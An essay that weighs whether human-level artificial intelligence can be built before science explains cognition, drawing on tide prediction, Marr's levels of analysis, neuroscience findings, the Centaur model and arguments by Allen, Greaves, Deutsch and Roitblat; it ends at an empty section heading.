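# Can human-level intelligence be modelled or built before science explains it?

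## What does it mean to model, explain or build intelligence?

Human intelligence is the set of abilities that let people learn, reason, plan, use language and handle unfamiliar problems. Cognitive scientists study it mainly through behaviour, and neuroscientists study it mainly through the brain. Neither field has an accepted theory of cognition, meaning an account of how the workings of the brain or mind produce intelligent behaviour. Engineers have nonetheless tried since the 1950s to build machines with the same abilities. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes the 1955 workshop proposal by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" (AI), and three colleagues. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Researchers still dispute whether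 intelligence has to be described this precisely before it can be built.

A machine with human-level intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). It can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do, though Roitblat points out that it need not do them in the same way. Researchers disagree about the exact standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary too much for "human level" to be a fixed point, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general to begin with. The rough definition is enough here because the arguments below would apply whichever standard is used.

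### Two arguments from a missing theory

The argument from the missing theory runs as follows.

1. Science has no theory of cognition.
2. Engineers can build a human-level machine only from a theory of cognition.
3. Therefore engineers cannot build a human-level machine now.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The premise that science has no such theory is the easier one to defend. Roitblat finds many definitions of general intelligence but "no plausible theory of it". The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same complaint about both people and machines. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) writes that nobody knows what intelligence is, how to measure it, or what the smallest thing is that would produce it.

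Whether building intelligence requires a theory of it is contested, and some writers make the claim more strongly than others. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls our limited understanding of brains a major obstacle, which is a weaker claim than saying AGI cannot be built without that understanding. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) goes further and describes AGI as "fundamentally theory limited", against the common view that it is limited by data and computing capacity. It also assumes that AGI is possible in principle, so on this view the limit lasts only until someone finds the theory.

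In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no computer program will ever reproduce what a human being does. They reason that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody will ever construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. They call this "a claim about the availability of models". It does not depend on hardware being too slow or on people having immaterial souls, and both are strict materialists.

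The argument from limited minds borrows the contested premise and adds two about people.

1. Engineers can build a human-level machine only from a theory of cognition.
2. Human minds must find that theory.
3. Minds like ours may be unable to find it.
4. Therefore the work must wait for smarter humans, or will never succeed.

As written, the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If human minds *may* be unable to find the theory, it follows only that the work *may* have to wait. To show that it *must* wait, a defender has to show that human minds cannot find the theory, which is much harder. The premise that humans must find the theory also rules out, without argument, any help from machines below human level.

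The physicist Stephen Hsu came close to this argument in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (2015), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Hsu thought that the inner workings of a brain, or of a complex machine intelligence, might be incomprehensible to today's human minds, and expected genetically enhanced people to drive change over the following century. Hsu accepted that a researcher might stumble on a design that performs better than anyone can explain, but found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension. This is a weaker claim than saying that any success at all requires theory, because it makes theory a condition only of steady progress.

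Both arguments therefore depend on the premise that engineers need a theory of cognition to build a human-level machine. If that premise is false, both fail, however little scientists know and however limited human minds turn out to be.

### Three senses of "model"

Whether a theory has to come first depends on what the engineer is trying to make. The word "model" is ambiguous here, since it can mean something that explains a system, predicts its behaviour, or performs the same function.

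*A Correct Tide Table*, by John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, gave shipmasters bound for London the time of high water at London Bridge for every day of 1684. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) describes his method. Flamsteed combined a small set of harbour records, from Tower Wharf in late 1661 and from Tower Wharf and Greenwich in the summer of 1682, with an astronomer's knowledge of where the Moon and Sun would be.

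Nobody at that time had a satisfactory explanation of tides. Galileo had attributed them to the Earth's motion, which would produce one high tide a day, but sailors saw two. The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher blamed "nitrous effluvia" from the Moon. Isaac Newton published an explanation based on gravity in 1687, near the end of Flamsteed's series of tables, which covered 1683 to 1688.

A table of this sort needs a pattern and can do without a cause. Hydro International's *Tide Prediction in Colonial America* traces most early predictions to a single number for each harbour, the delay between the Moon's crossing of the meridian and the next high water. From there, high water comes about 48 minutes later each day. Henry Philips improved on this rule for London with a correction that swings by up to 45 minutes either way over 15 days. In modern notation, the time of high water on day *d*,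 in minutes, is roughly

t(d) = t₀ + 48d + 45 cos(2πd/15 + φ)

where t₀ and φ are constants that set the starting time and the timing of the correction. Gravity appears nowhere in it.

The formula is a predictive model because it forecasts what a system will do, whether or not it shows why. Newton's theory is an explanatory model because it shows why the system behaves as it does. The records were still necessary because real oceans have coastlines and shallows. Shortly after 1767, Richard and George Holden based their tide tables for Liverpool on Daniel Bernoulli's development of Newton's theory, but they needed four years of observations by the local dockmaster to adjust the general scheme to that port.

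A functional equivalent does the same tasks as another system, even if it works differently inside. High tide keeps a ship in port afloat. A wet dock does too, using a basin with a gate that holds the water in when the sea drops. Woodworth mentions one at Lothal in the Indus Valley, built some four thousand years before Newton explained the tides. The dock is equivalent to the tide only for that task, since it can't carry a ship upriver. AGI would be a functional equivalent of human intelligence in the same sense, but for a very long list of tasks.

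Explaining and predicting can pull apart even when a correct theory is to hand. The statistician Galit Shmueli shows why with a standard breakdown of the error that a model makes on new cases. In Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, the expected squared error is a sum:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the estimate

Var(Y) is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form. The variance of the estimate comes from fitting the model to a limited sample, and it tends to grow as the model gets more elaborate. A scientist who wants to explain tries to reduce bias, because the model is supposed to match the real causes. A forecaster cares only about the total error, and will accept a false but simple model if it reduces variance more than it increases bias. A "wrong" model can therefore predict better than the correct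 one. Shmueli complains that many scientists assume a model that explains well will also predict well. The argument from the missing theory depends on something like the converse, that nobody can succeed in practice without the explanation. Tide tables are a counterexample to that as a general rule.

Predicting the Moon is also an easy case, because its motion is regular. Landgrebe and Smith deny that human behaviour has the kind of regularity that would let past records stand in for future ones. Even if they are right that people can't be forecast this way, it doesn't follow that nobody can build a functional equivalent. Two good translators given the same page will produce different translations, and a machine can produce a third good one without predicting either of them. AGI requires competence across human tasks, which is a looser requirement than forecasting what any particular human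 will do.

A tide table predicts the tide but cannot lift a ship, so predicting a tide is clearly different from building an equivalent of one. But much intellectual work produces words or numbers, and predicting that output can amount to doing the work. A system that could predict exactly what a competent accountant would write in answer to a question would also have answered the question.

### What, how and in what hardware

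"Theory" is as loose a word as "model". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information, and used a cash register as one example. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both minds and AI systems.

Explaining the register at the computational level means saying what it computes and why. It adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because addition is the operation that meets all of the following expectations shoppers have of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which items are rung up, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price.

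The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the notation. A register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, while a binary register would reach the same total by a different routine. The implementation level concerns the physical parts. Cogs, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the same routine. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a shopkeeper can know that the register adds without knowing how. Marr similarly distinguished explaining the principles of flight from explaining the mechanism by which a bird flies, an example that *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes up.

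A theory of human intelligence might be missing at any of these levels, and how much the gap matters to a builder depends on the level. At the computational level, nobody has settled what general intelligence computes. Roitblat cites a list of 70 definitions of intelligence. He objects to the proposal that intelligence maximises some quantity, because somebody would still have to specify the quantity and say why maximising it counts as intelligence. This looks like a serious gap for an engineer, who would seem to need a specification. At the algorithmic level, we don't know which procedures and representations the brain uses. An engineer needs some procedure, but not necessarily the brain's. How neurons physically carry out the procedure matters a great deal to someone who wants to copy a brain, and much less to someone working in silicon.

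Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate even the point about specifications. As Ku and colleagues explain, people write down the training objective, which is chiefly to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Training then finds the algorithms and representations, which remain largely opaque. Developers therefore have a precise computational-level account of text prediction, which few people would call a definition of intelligence, and a poor account of the algorithmic level below it.

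Knowing a language model's training objective still helps predict its behaviour. The objective rewards probable text, so McCoy and colleagues, in 2024 work that Ku and colleagues describe, predicted that language models would do worse whenever the right answer was an improbable string, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4, an early model of this kind, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, a number that people write less often.

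Roitblat uses a puzzle to argue that intelligence is not behaviour, and it gives another reason why the procedure matters. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut from a chequerboard. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A solver could instead notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the remaining squares are not evenly split between the colours. Both methods give the right answer for this board, but only the colouring argument also settles larger boards without a new search. Success on a test does not reveal which method produced it, so there is good reason to distrust a short test as evidence of generality. This is a weaker objection to functional equivalence itself, because a machine with only narrow tricks would fail at some human tasks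 and so would not be equivalent.

### Copies of brains, and consciousness

A whole brain emulation is much more specific than a functional equivalent of human intelligence. It is a computer copy of one particular brain, which its makers would build from measurements of that brain's parts and their activity. The counterpart for tides would be a scale model of the Thames estuary, with every bend and sandbank in place and a pump at the seaward end. High water would reach the miniature London Bridge at the right moment even if the modeller could not explain the length of the delay. But the modeller would have to get the flow of water right in each stretch of channel.

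AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a premise-by-premise summary of Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's case against human-level AI by 2045, distinguishes between understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, and creating something equivalent from scratch. Even with good scans, duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave. Emulation therefore requires a theory of neurons, and may or may not also require a theory of cognition.

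Landgrebe and Smith add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single course of events and would not be a predictive model of the open environment around that brain. A defender of emulation can accept this, because people also act in their environment without such a model of it.

Neither argument concerns consciousness, the felt experience of seeing red or being in pain. Kelly suggests that intelligence is probably a computational quantity and consciousness a matter of experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a framework with five levels for assessing consciousness in AI. The first level is behaviour and the second is information processing. The other three divide up what Marr called implementation: the system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. A theorist who ties consciousness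 to a living body can hold that no computer ever made has been conscious and still expect computers to do all the intellectual work that people do.

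## How much of human intelligence can science explain today?

The first premise of the argument from the missing theory, that science has no theory of cognition, is true of human intelligence as a whole, but researchers can explain some of the brain's simpler jobs down to single cells. Roland (2023), in *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains*, regards the cell biology of brains as relatively well understood, but considers accounts of how neurons together produce what brains can do still tentative and incomplete.

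### What a theory would have to do

By Popov's (2023) strict standard, a convincing theory of memory would predict exactly how a particular person will behave in any new memory task. The theorist may estimate the theory's parameters for that person beforehand with separate tests, but may not adjust them to fit the new results. If such adjustments were allowed, a flexible enough theory could match any result. A theory of cognition would have to do the same for reasoning, language and the rest of mental life.

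Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition must name the mechanisms behind behaviour, and that those mechanisms must rule some behaviour out. They point out that no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories of events to get easier to recall over time. They therefore require an explanatory model, while a purely predictive one could in principle meet Popov's standard.

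### What researchers can explain

Neurons signal with electrical pulses, and in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a pulse arises. The central one is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current from outside. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each g sets how easily that current can flow, each E is the voltage at which it stops, and m, h and n describe how far the sodium and potassium channels are open. A rise in voltage opens the sodium channels, which let in positive charge and raise the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut, slower potassium channels let positive charge out, and the pulse ends.

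That model explains one component. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) lists it among many good models of individual mechanisms, but complains that neuroscientists keep discovering effects without a comparably strong standard model to derive them from.

Reward learning has an explanation at the level of the procedure. A learner can improve its predictions by computing, from moment to moment,

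δ = r + γP(next) − P(now)

where r is the reward just received, P is the future reward that the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 shortly after a light comes on, and ignore the discount. At first the monkey expects nothing, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once it has learned the pattern it expects 1, so the juice gives a δ of 0, and leaving the juice out gives −1. Neurons that release dopamine follow the same pattern. They fire in a burst for unexpected juice, carry on at their usual rate for expected juice, and go briefly quiet when expected juice fails to come. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, credit these cells with showing theorists that the brain learns this way.

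Neuroscience has also had success in explaining the sense of direction. In the standard model, cells form a ring, with one cell for each heading. Neighbouring cells excite each other and distant cells suppress each other, so only one bump of activity survives, and turning the head moves the bump round the ring. Biologists have found such a circuit in the fly's brain. Artificial networks trained to track their own movement developed the same mechanism.

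In early vision, cells in the retina respond to contrast between a spot and its surroundings. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so signalling only the differences saves energy. At a later stage, "simple" cells respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and "complex" cells respond to the same edge over a range of places. But Whittington and Dorrell say that for vision as a whole, researchers don't know the brain's algorithm and often can't even say what the task is. They add that many of the successes involve simple, well-defined algorithms, such as adding up turns to keep track of heading.

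The models of dopamine and heading treat a neuron as a point with no branches, and Whittington and Dorrell reluctantly guess that the branches rarely determine which algorithm a brain uses. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found far more computing power in single human neurons than in rodent ones, partly because of the human neurons' sprawling branches. If that power matters for thinking, theories based on rodents and simplified neurons may leave out part of what is distinctive about people.

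### Reasoning, concepts and learning from a few examples

Science has no comparable explanation for the abilities people usually mean by intelligence. A child who sees two pictures of giraffes can usually pick out a third. The two pictures also fit "tall animals", "yellow things" and "animals in this book", so the child must have some inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Psychologists have models that reproduce particular results about how people learn categories, but they can't list the biases that make children so good at it or explain how a person comes up with a concept nobody has taught them.

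Existing models also transfer poorly between tasks, whereas a theory of cognition would have to transfer well, since the same person does all of them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, point out that prospect theory, an influential account of how people make choices, doesn't explain how they learn or plan. They also took a model of how people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs and applied it to a version with three. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 33% for random guessing. They made no such comparison for an experiment on logical reasoning, because it was unclear how to build a cognitive model that could transfer anything from the other tasks.

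### Why the experiments do not add up

The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell raised this problem at a symposium of leading experimenters. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), he praised their papers, then asked what psychology would have after thirty more years of equally good ones. He listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they used to investigate them, such as whether the mind works on several things at once or one at a time. The questions never seemed to get settled. One puzzle about how people recall sounds played to both ears had produced hundreds of papers over 18 years, and *Science* had just published a new explanation.

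Newell blamed this partly on people's flexibility, because the same person can do the same task by different methods. Averaging over those methods then produces patterns that don't describe any individual. If ten people each learn a word pair in one step, but on ten different trials, their average score will rise steadily, and a psychologist who sees only the average will conclude that learning is gradual.

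Newell wanted psychologists to build models complete enough to perform the task, and to study one complicated task, such as chess, from every side. Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication of numbers like 17 and 638 came close to what he had in mind. Dansereau timed each mental step in separate small experiments, then used those times to predict performance on the whole problem. Newell's most ambitious proposal was a single program that could do all the experimental tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he spent much of his later career on one, called Soar, and was still working on it when he died in 1992.

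Orr and colleagues consider Soar and its rival ACT-R the most prominent of today's mature "cognitive architectures", programs that use one fixed set of mechanisms for many tasks. Christian Lebiere, one of Orr's co-authors, helped develop ACT-R. These programs are a real answer to Newell, but they haven't united the field. Wulff (2025) finds that integration across the cognitive sciences remains limited, with exceptions such as research on teaching children to read. Neuroscience has a similar problem. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) attributes this to the number of possible hypotheses about a system with hundreds of regions and thousands of cell types. Almost all of these hypotheses are wrong, so testing one at a time seldom explains how the system works. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) repeats a well-known description of neuroscience as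 "theory-poor but model-rich".

The best-known recent attempt at unification is predictive processing, together with the closely related Bayesian brain hypothesis. The idea is that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself by the error. In the simplest case the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (signal − old estimate)

K = σ²_old / (σ²_old + σ²_signal)

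where each σ² measures how uncertain that source is. Say you expect a friend's voice from straight ahead, and your ears put it 20 degrees to the left. If the expectation and the ears are equally reliable, K is 1/2 and you should hear the voice at 10 degrees. In a noisy room that makes the ears' variance three times the expectation's, K falls to 1/4 and you should hear it at 5.

Proponents apply the same scheme to perception, action and learning, which gives it the breadth Newell asked for. But a theorist who chooses the expectation and the variances after seeing the results can fit many different results, so the scheme makes risky predictions only when someone measures those quantities independently. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* traces the hypothesis to a metaphor and calls its standing as a real mechanism "deeply contested and persistently unresolved". The neuroscientist Romain Brette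 goes further, arguing in an interview with Middlebrooks (*Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, 2026) that neither prediction nor computation is enough to explain cognition. In December 2026, two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating in The Transmitter whether brains compute at all (*Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?*, 2026). Predictive processing has given many researchers a common vocabulary, but it isn't yet an accepted theory.

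### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscientists just need more data by studying a chip that engineers already understand. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's early game console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502, traced its wiring and written a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation, treated each game as a behaviour, and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

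"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. In 1,560 cases, no game did. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped just one. The rest, a little under half, made no difference. The 186 transistors perform small operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while it was starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist who saw only the test results could wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

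Their other methods also produced results that look like neuroscience. Some transistors switched more often at particular screen brightnesses, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond more to particular edges, but none of these transistors had a direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of its operation. A statistical test for which regions influence which identified some connections correctly, but it missed an obvious one in *Pitfall* and wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When the researchers reduced all the activity to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but knowing about them does little to explain how it works.

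An electrical engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using a few small stores and an arithmetic unit, and starts again. None of the methods recovered that cycle, even though the researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and could record everything.

A brain is very unlike a 6502, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. Brains evolved, and they are slow, noisy and massively parallel. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it behaves identically every time and has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. A better objection is that starting up a video game uses many functions at once, while a good experimenter looks for a task that isolates one. Jonas and Kording accept that their damage tests would have told them more if the chip had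 been repeating a single operation, but they reply that tasks that isolate one function are very hard to find for brains too.

There may also be a reason single neurons are more informative than single transistors. Whittington and Dorrell argue that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing takes energy, so when two neurons represent two unrelated quantities, the arrangement that uses the least energy is often for each neuron to represent one. A recording from one cell can then reveal what the brain is keeping track of. Nothing in the 6502's design pushed its transistors towards representing one quantity each.

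I think the chip study is good evidence that these methods don't produce a theory by themselves, but weak evidence that brains are beyond understanding.

According to Jonas and Kording, the most obvious help would have been better theories, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. Researchers in the dopamine work did roughly that, as they already had a candidate algorithm to compare with the recordings.

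### Centaur, a model of what people choose

Binz and colleagues tried to cover many tasks at once by starting from behaviour. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. They then further trained Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%. Specialised cognitive models scored 0.56 (57%) and the original Llama 0.58 (56%). Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.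 It also predicted choices well when a task was changed. On the three-option task where the older cognitive model failed, it gave people's choices a typical probability of about 66%.

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. Orr and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably learn any data with some statistical regularity, including behaviour that no human would produce. They also object that Llama's 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, vastly outnumber the choices. That comparison is a little unfair, because the extra training left those parameters unchanged and added only 0.15% more, though this is still about 100 million, or ten for every choice. The tests on new people and new tasks are a better check for mere memorising than any count of parameters.

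Other critics question how human Centaur's behaviour is. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports a counter-study suggesting that the model was just very good at memorising patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that on a well-known decision task, Llama Maverick, a newer general-purpose model, predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, and the difference was not statistically significant. If models with different training fit the same choices equally well, the fit can't show that any of them works the way people do.

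Centaur may still help someone find an explanation, as an example from Binz and colleagues shows. People in one experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the model did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting positive ratings and following the best expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the model improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5, and it is short enough to read in a line or two.

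This is a modest success, on one task with fewer than 100 participants, but it shows that researchers can use a predictive model to find an explanatory one. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so neither they nor their critics think it is one yet.

### What intelligence tests measure

Intelligence tests are reliable, and their scores help to predict how people do at school, but they don't show that psychologists understand intelligence better than this. An IQ score measures where a person stands relative to other people. By convention, the average is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Lap times rank racing cars in much the same way, and nobody could learn how an engine works from a complete set of them. If every car has the same kind of engine, the engine contributes nothing to the differences between their times.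 Similarly, an ability that all healthy people share to the same degree would contribute nothing to the differences between their scores, however essential it was to thinking.

The most famous finding from these tests is that people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, called *g*. They cannot tell from the scores alone whether *g* is a single thing in the brain, because quite different mechanisms would produce the same pattern. Suppose one general ability accounts for half of the variation in each test's scores, and the other half is specific to the test. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.5. Now suppose instead that there is no general ability, only 100 small, unrelated ones, and that each test adds up a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their correlation will be about 25/50,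 which is again 0.5.

Newell suggested making better use of intelligence tests by writing a single program that could take a standard one, such as the Stanford-Binet. A psychologist can score a person's answers without knowing how the person reached them, but the programmer would have had to specify a method for every question. At the time, such a program would have been a theory of sorts. That is no longer necessarily true, because developers can now train a system to answer such questions without writing the method themselves.

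### What neuroscientists think

For *Will we ever understand the brain?* (August 2025), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre put that question to 12 researchers. Most suggested complete understanding may stay out of reach. Megha Sehgal, who studies single neurons, said the field barely understands even how they process information. Arjun Bharioke said neuroscientists have no general rules for guessing what a given circuit of neurons will do.

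Peter Dayan thought complete understanding was the wrong target. Physicists have a very successful model of particles and are still working on its gaps. Similarly, a coarse account of the brain could be good enough to design treatments. Practical results so far fit that view. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* credits neuroscience with "some progress in several areas", including the treatment of addiction and implants that restore vision.

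The 12 also disagreed about whether building a mind would count as understanding one. Bharioke said a replica wouldn't satisfy him unless he could predict what it would do. Dileep George, an AI researcher at DeepMind, thought understanding the brain would involve building systems that generalise as flexibly as people do, from as little data, and then mapping them onto the brain's circuits. On his view, scientists couldn't fully explain the brain before building such systems.

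## Must a theory of intelligence come before a machine that has it?

According to the argument from the missing theory, the theory must come before the machine, the reverse of Dileep George's order. Defenders of this argument include a co-founder of Microsoft, a pioneer of quantum computing and several neuroscientists, and they don't all want the theory for the same purpose.

### Three routes to the software

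In MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known argument that the theory must come first. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, a turning point known as the singularity. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write smarter software, which "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the passage.

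As AI Impacts reads the argument, the software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would be slow because of what they call the complexity brake. They argue in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, so nobody can count on the next one arriving by 2045.

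Scanning a brain would not remove the need to understand how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates a comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

The brake is believable for the route through neuroscience. Researchers spent decades modelling neurons as simple points, and now have evidence that single human neurons compute far more than rodent ones. The argument is much weaker for building from scratch, because an engineer who does that isn't describing a natural system and can choose a design simpler than a brain. The brake would slow that engineer only if the work required a theory of the brain first, which is the point in dispute. The list of routes is also hard to reconcile with the sentence about prior understanding. If building from scratch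 is a separate route, understanding human cognition is one way to get the software and not a requirement.

Allen and Greaves also doubted that route because AI research in 2011 looked far from the goal and did not seem to be speeding up. AI Impacts judged that the article gave too little support to evaluate this forecast about pace, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Allen and Greaves allowed that the singularity might happen one day.

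### Explaining how people explain

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, holds that AGI can never be built without a theory of intelligence. He does think AGI is possible. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any desired precision. A brain is a physical object, so some program has its abilities.

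The difficulty is finding the program. Deutsch thinks people are general because they create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, an account of knowledge he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Nobody can yet say how a mind does the guessing, so programmers don't know what to write. Deutsch concludes that engineers need a philosophical explanation of it before they can build an AGI, and that finding one isn't a job for programmers or brain scientists.

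Deutsch's later interviews help explain why he thinks ordinary engineering won't be enough. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, he contrasts adding 357 to 753, which has a fixed goal, with gardening, where people work out what the garden should be while they are digging it. An engineer can optimise a program for tasks like addition because they have a score to improve. Deutsch thinks most of life is like gardening. He finds large language models very useful, and thinks he writes perhaps twice as fast with them, but describes their direction as "almost the opposite" of AGI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* records the same position from a talk: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

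The argument that nobody can program creativity because nobody can explain it assumes that someone has to write the program deliberately. People who write code line by line do need to know what it should do, but people who find it by search or training need only a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Deutsch's own argument that AGI is possible suggests another exception, since a detailed enough emulation of a brain would create explanations whether or not its makers knew how it did so. Cannon (2011) made that reply to Allen within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, though it depends on whether anyone can build such an emulation.

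In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch remarks that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. It follows that, without such a theory, nobody can prove that AGI needs one. He would probably accept this, because he says in the same conversation that these questions are a matter of argument, not proof.

### Telling whether a machine has it

Roitblat wants a theory mainly for a different purpose, to find out what a successful machine has succeeded at. For example, a test called Winogrande is based on pronoun puzzles. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and the test-taker has to say who "they" are. The designers thought this required common sense, but a program might do well just because "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" in ordinary text. Roitblat counted ten models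 with scores above 85%, but, as with the domino puzzle, we can't tell from the scores how any of them did it.

Roitblat also thinks that people give machines credit for human work, a problem he calls "anthropogenic debt". Developers choose the training data, the structure of the network, how it represents words and the task it is trained on. Users choose the problem and write the prompt. In his view, the machine only adjusts its parameters. He compares this to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet. Similarly, anyone who knows school algebra can use E = mc² now that Einstein has formulated it.

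These are good reasons to be careful with test scores, but they don't show that theory must come before the machine. An engineer could build a general intelligence and be unable to prove that it was one. We are in much the same position with other people, whose intelligence we judge by watching what they do over many years and in many kinds of work. A better objection is that machines depend on people to frame problems for them, because a machine that always needs this help can't do the full range of human tasks. Engineers can find out whether machines can take over that work by trying to build ones that do.

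AI systems have already overcome some of the limits Roitblat described. He wrote in 2025 that current models could not solve problems that need a new insight and have no known answer. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so the systems depend partly on people.

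Those results come close to a test that Deutsch has accepted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. A candidate framework for a problem that people chose doesn't pass this test. But Deutsch told Sana that the sign of progress toward AGI would be a published theory and not something "in the machine". If a machine's work could convince him, he should allow that the machine might come before the theory.

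### The case for more neuroscience

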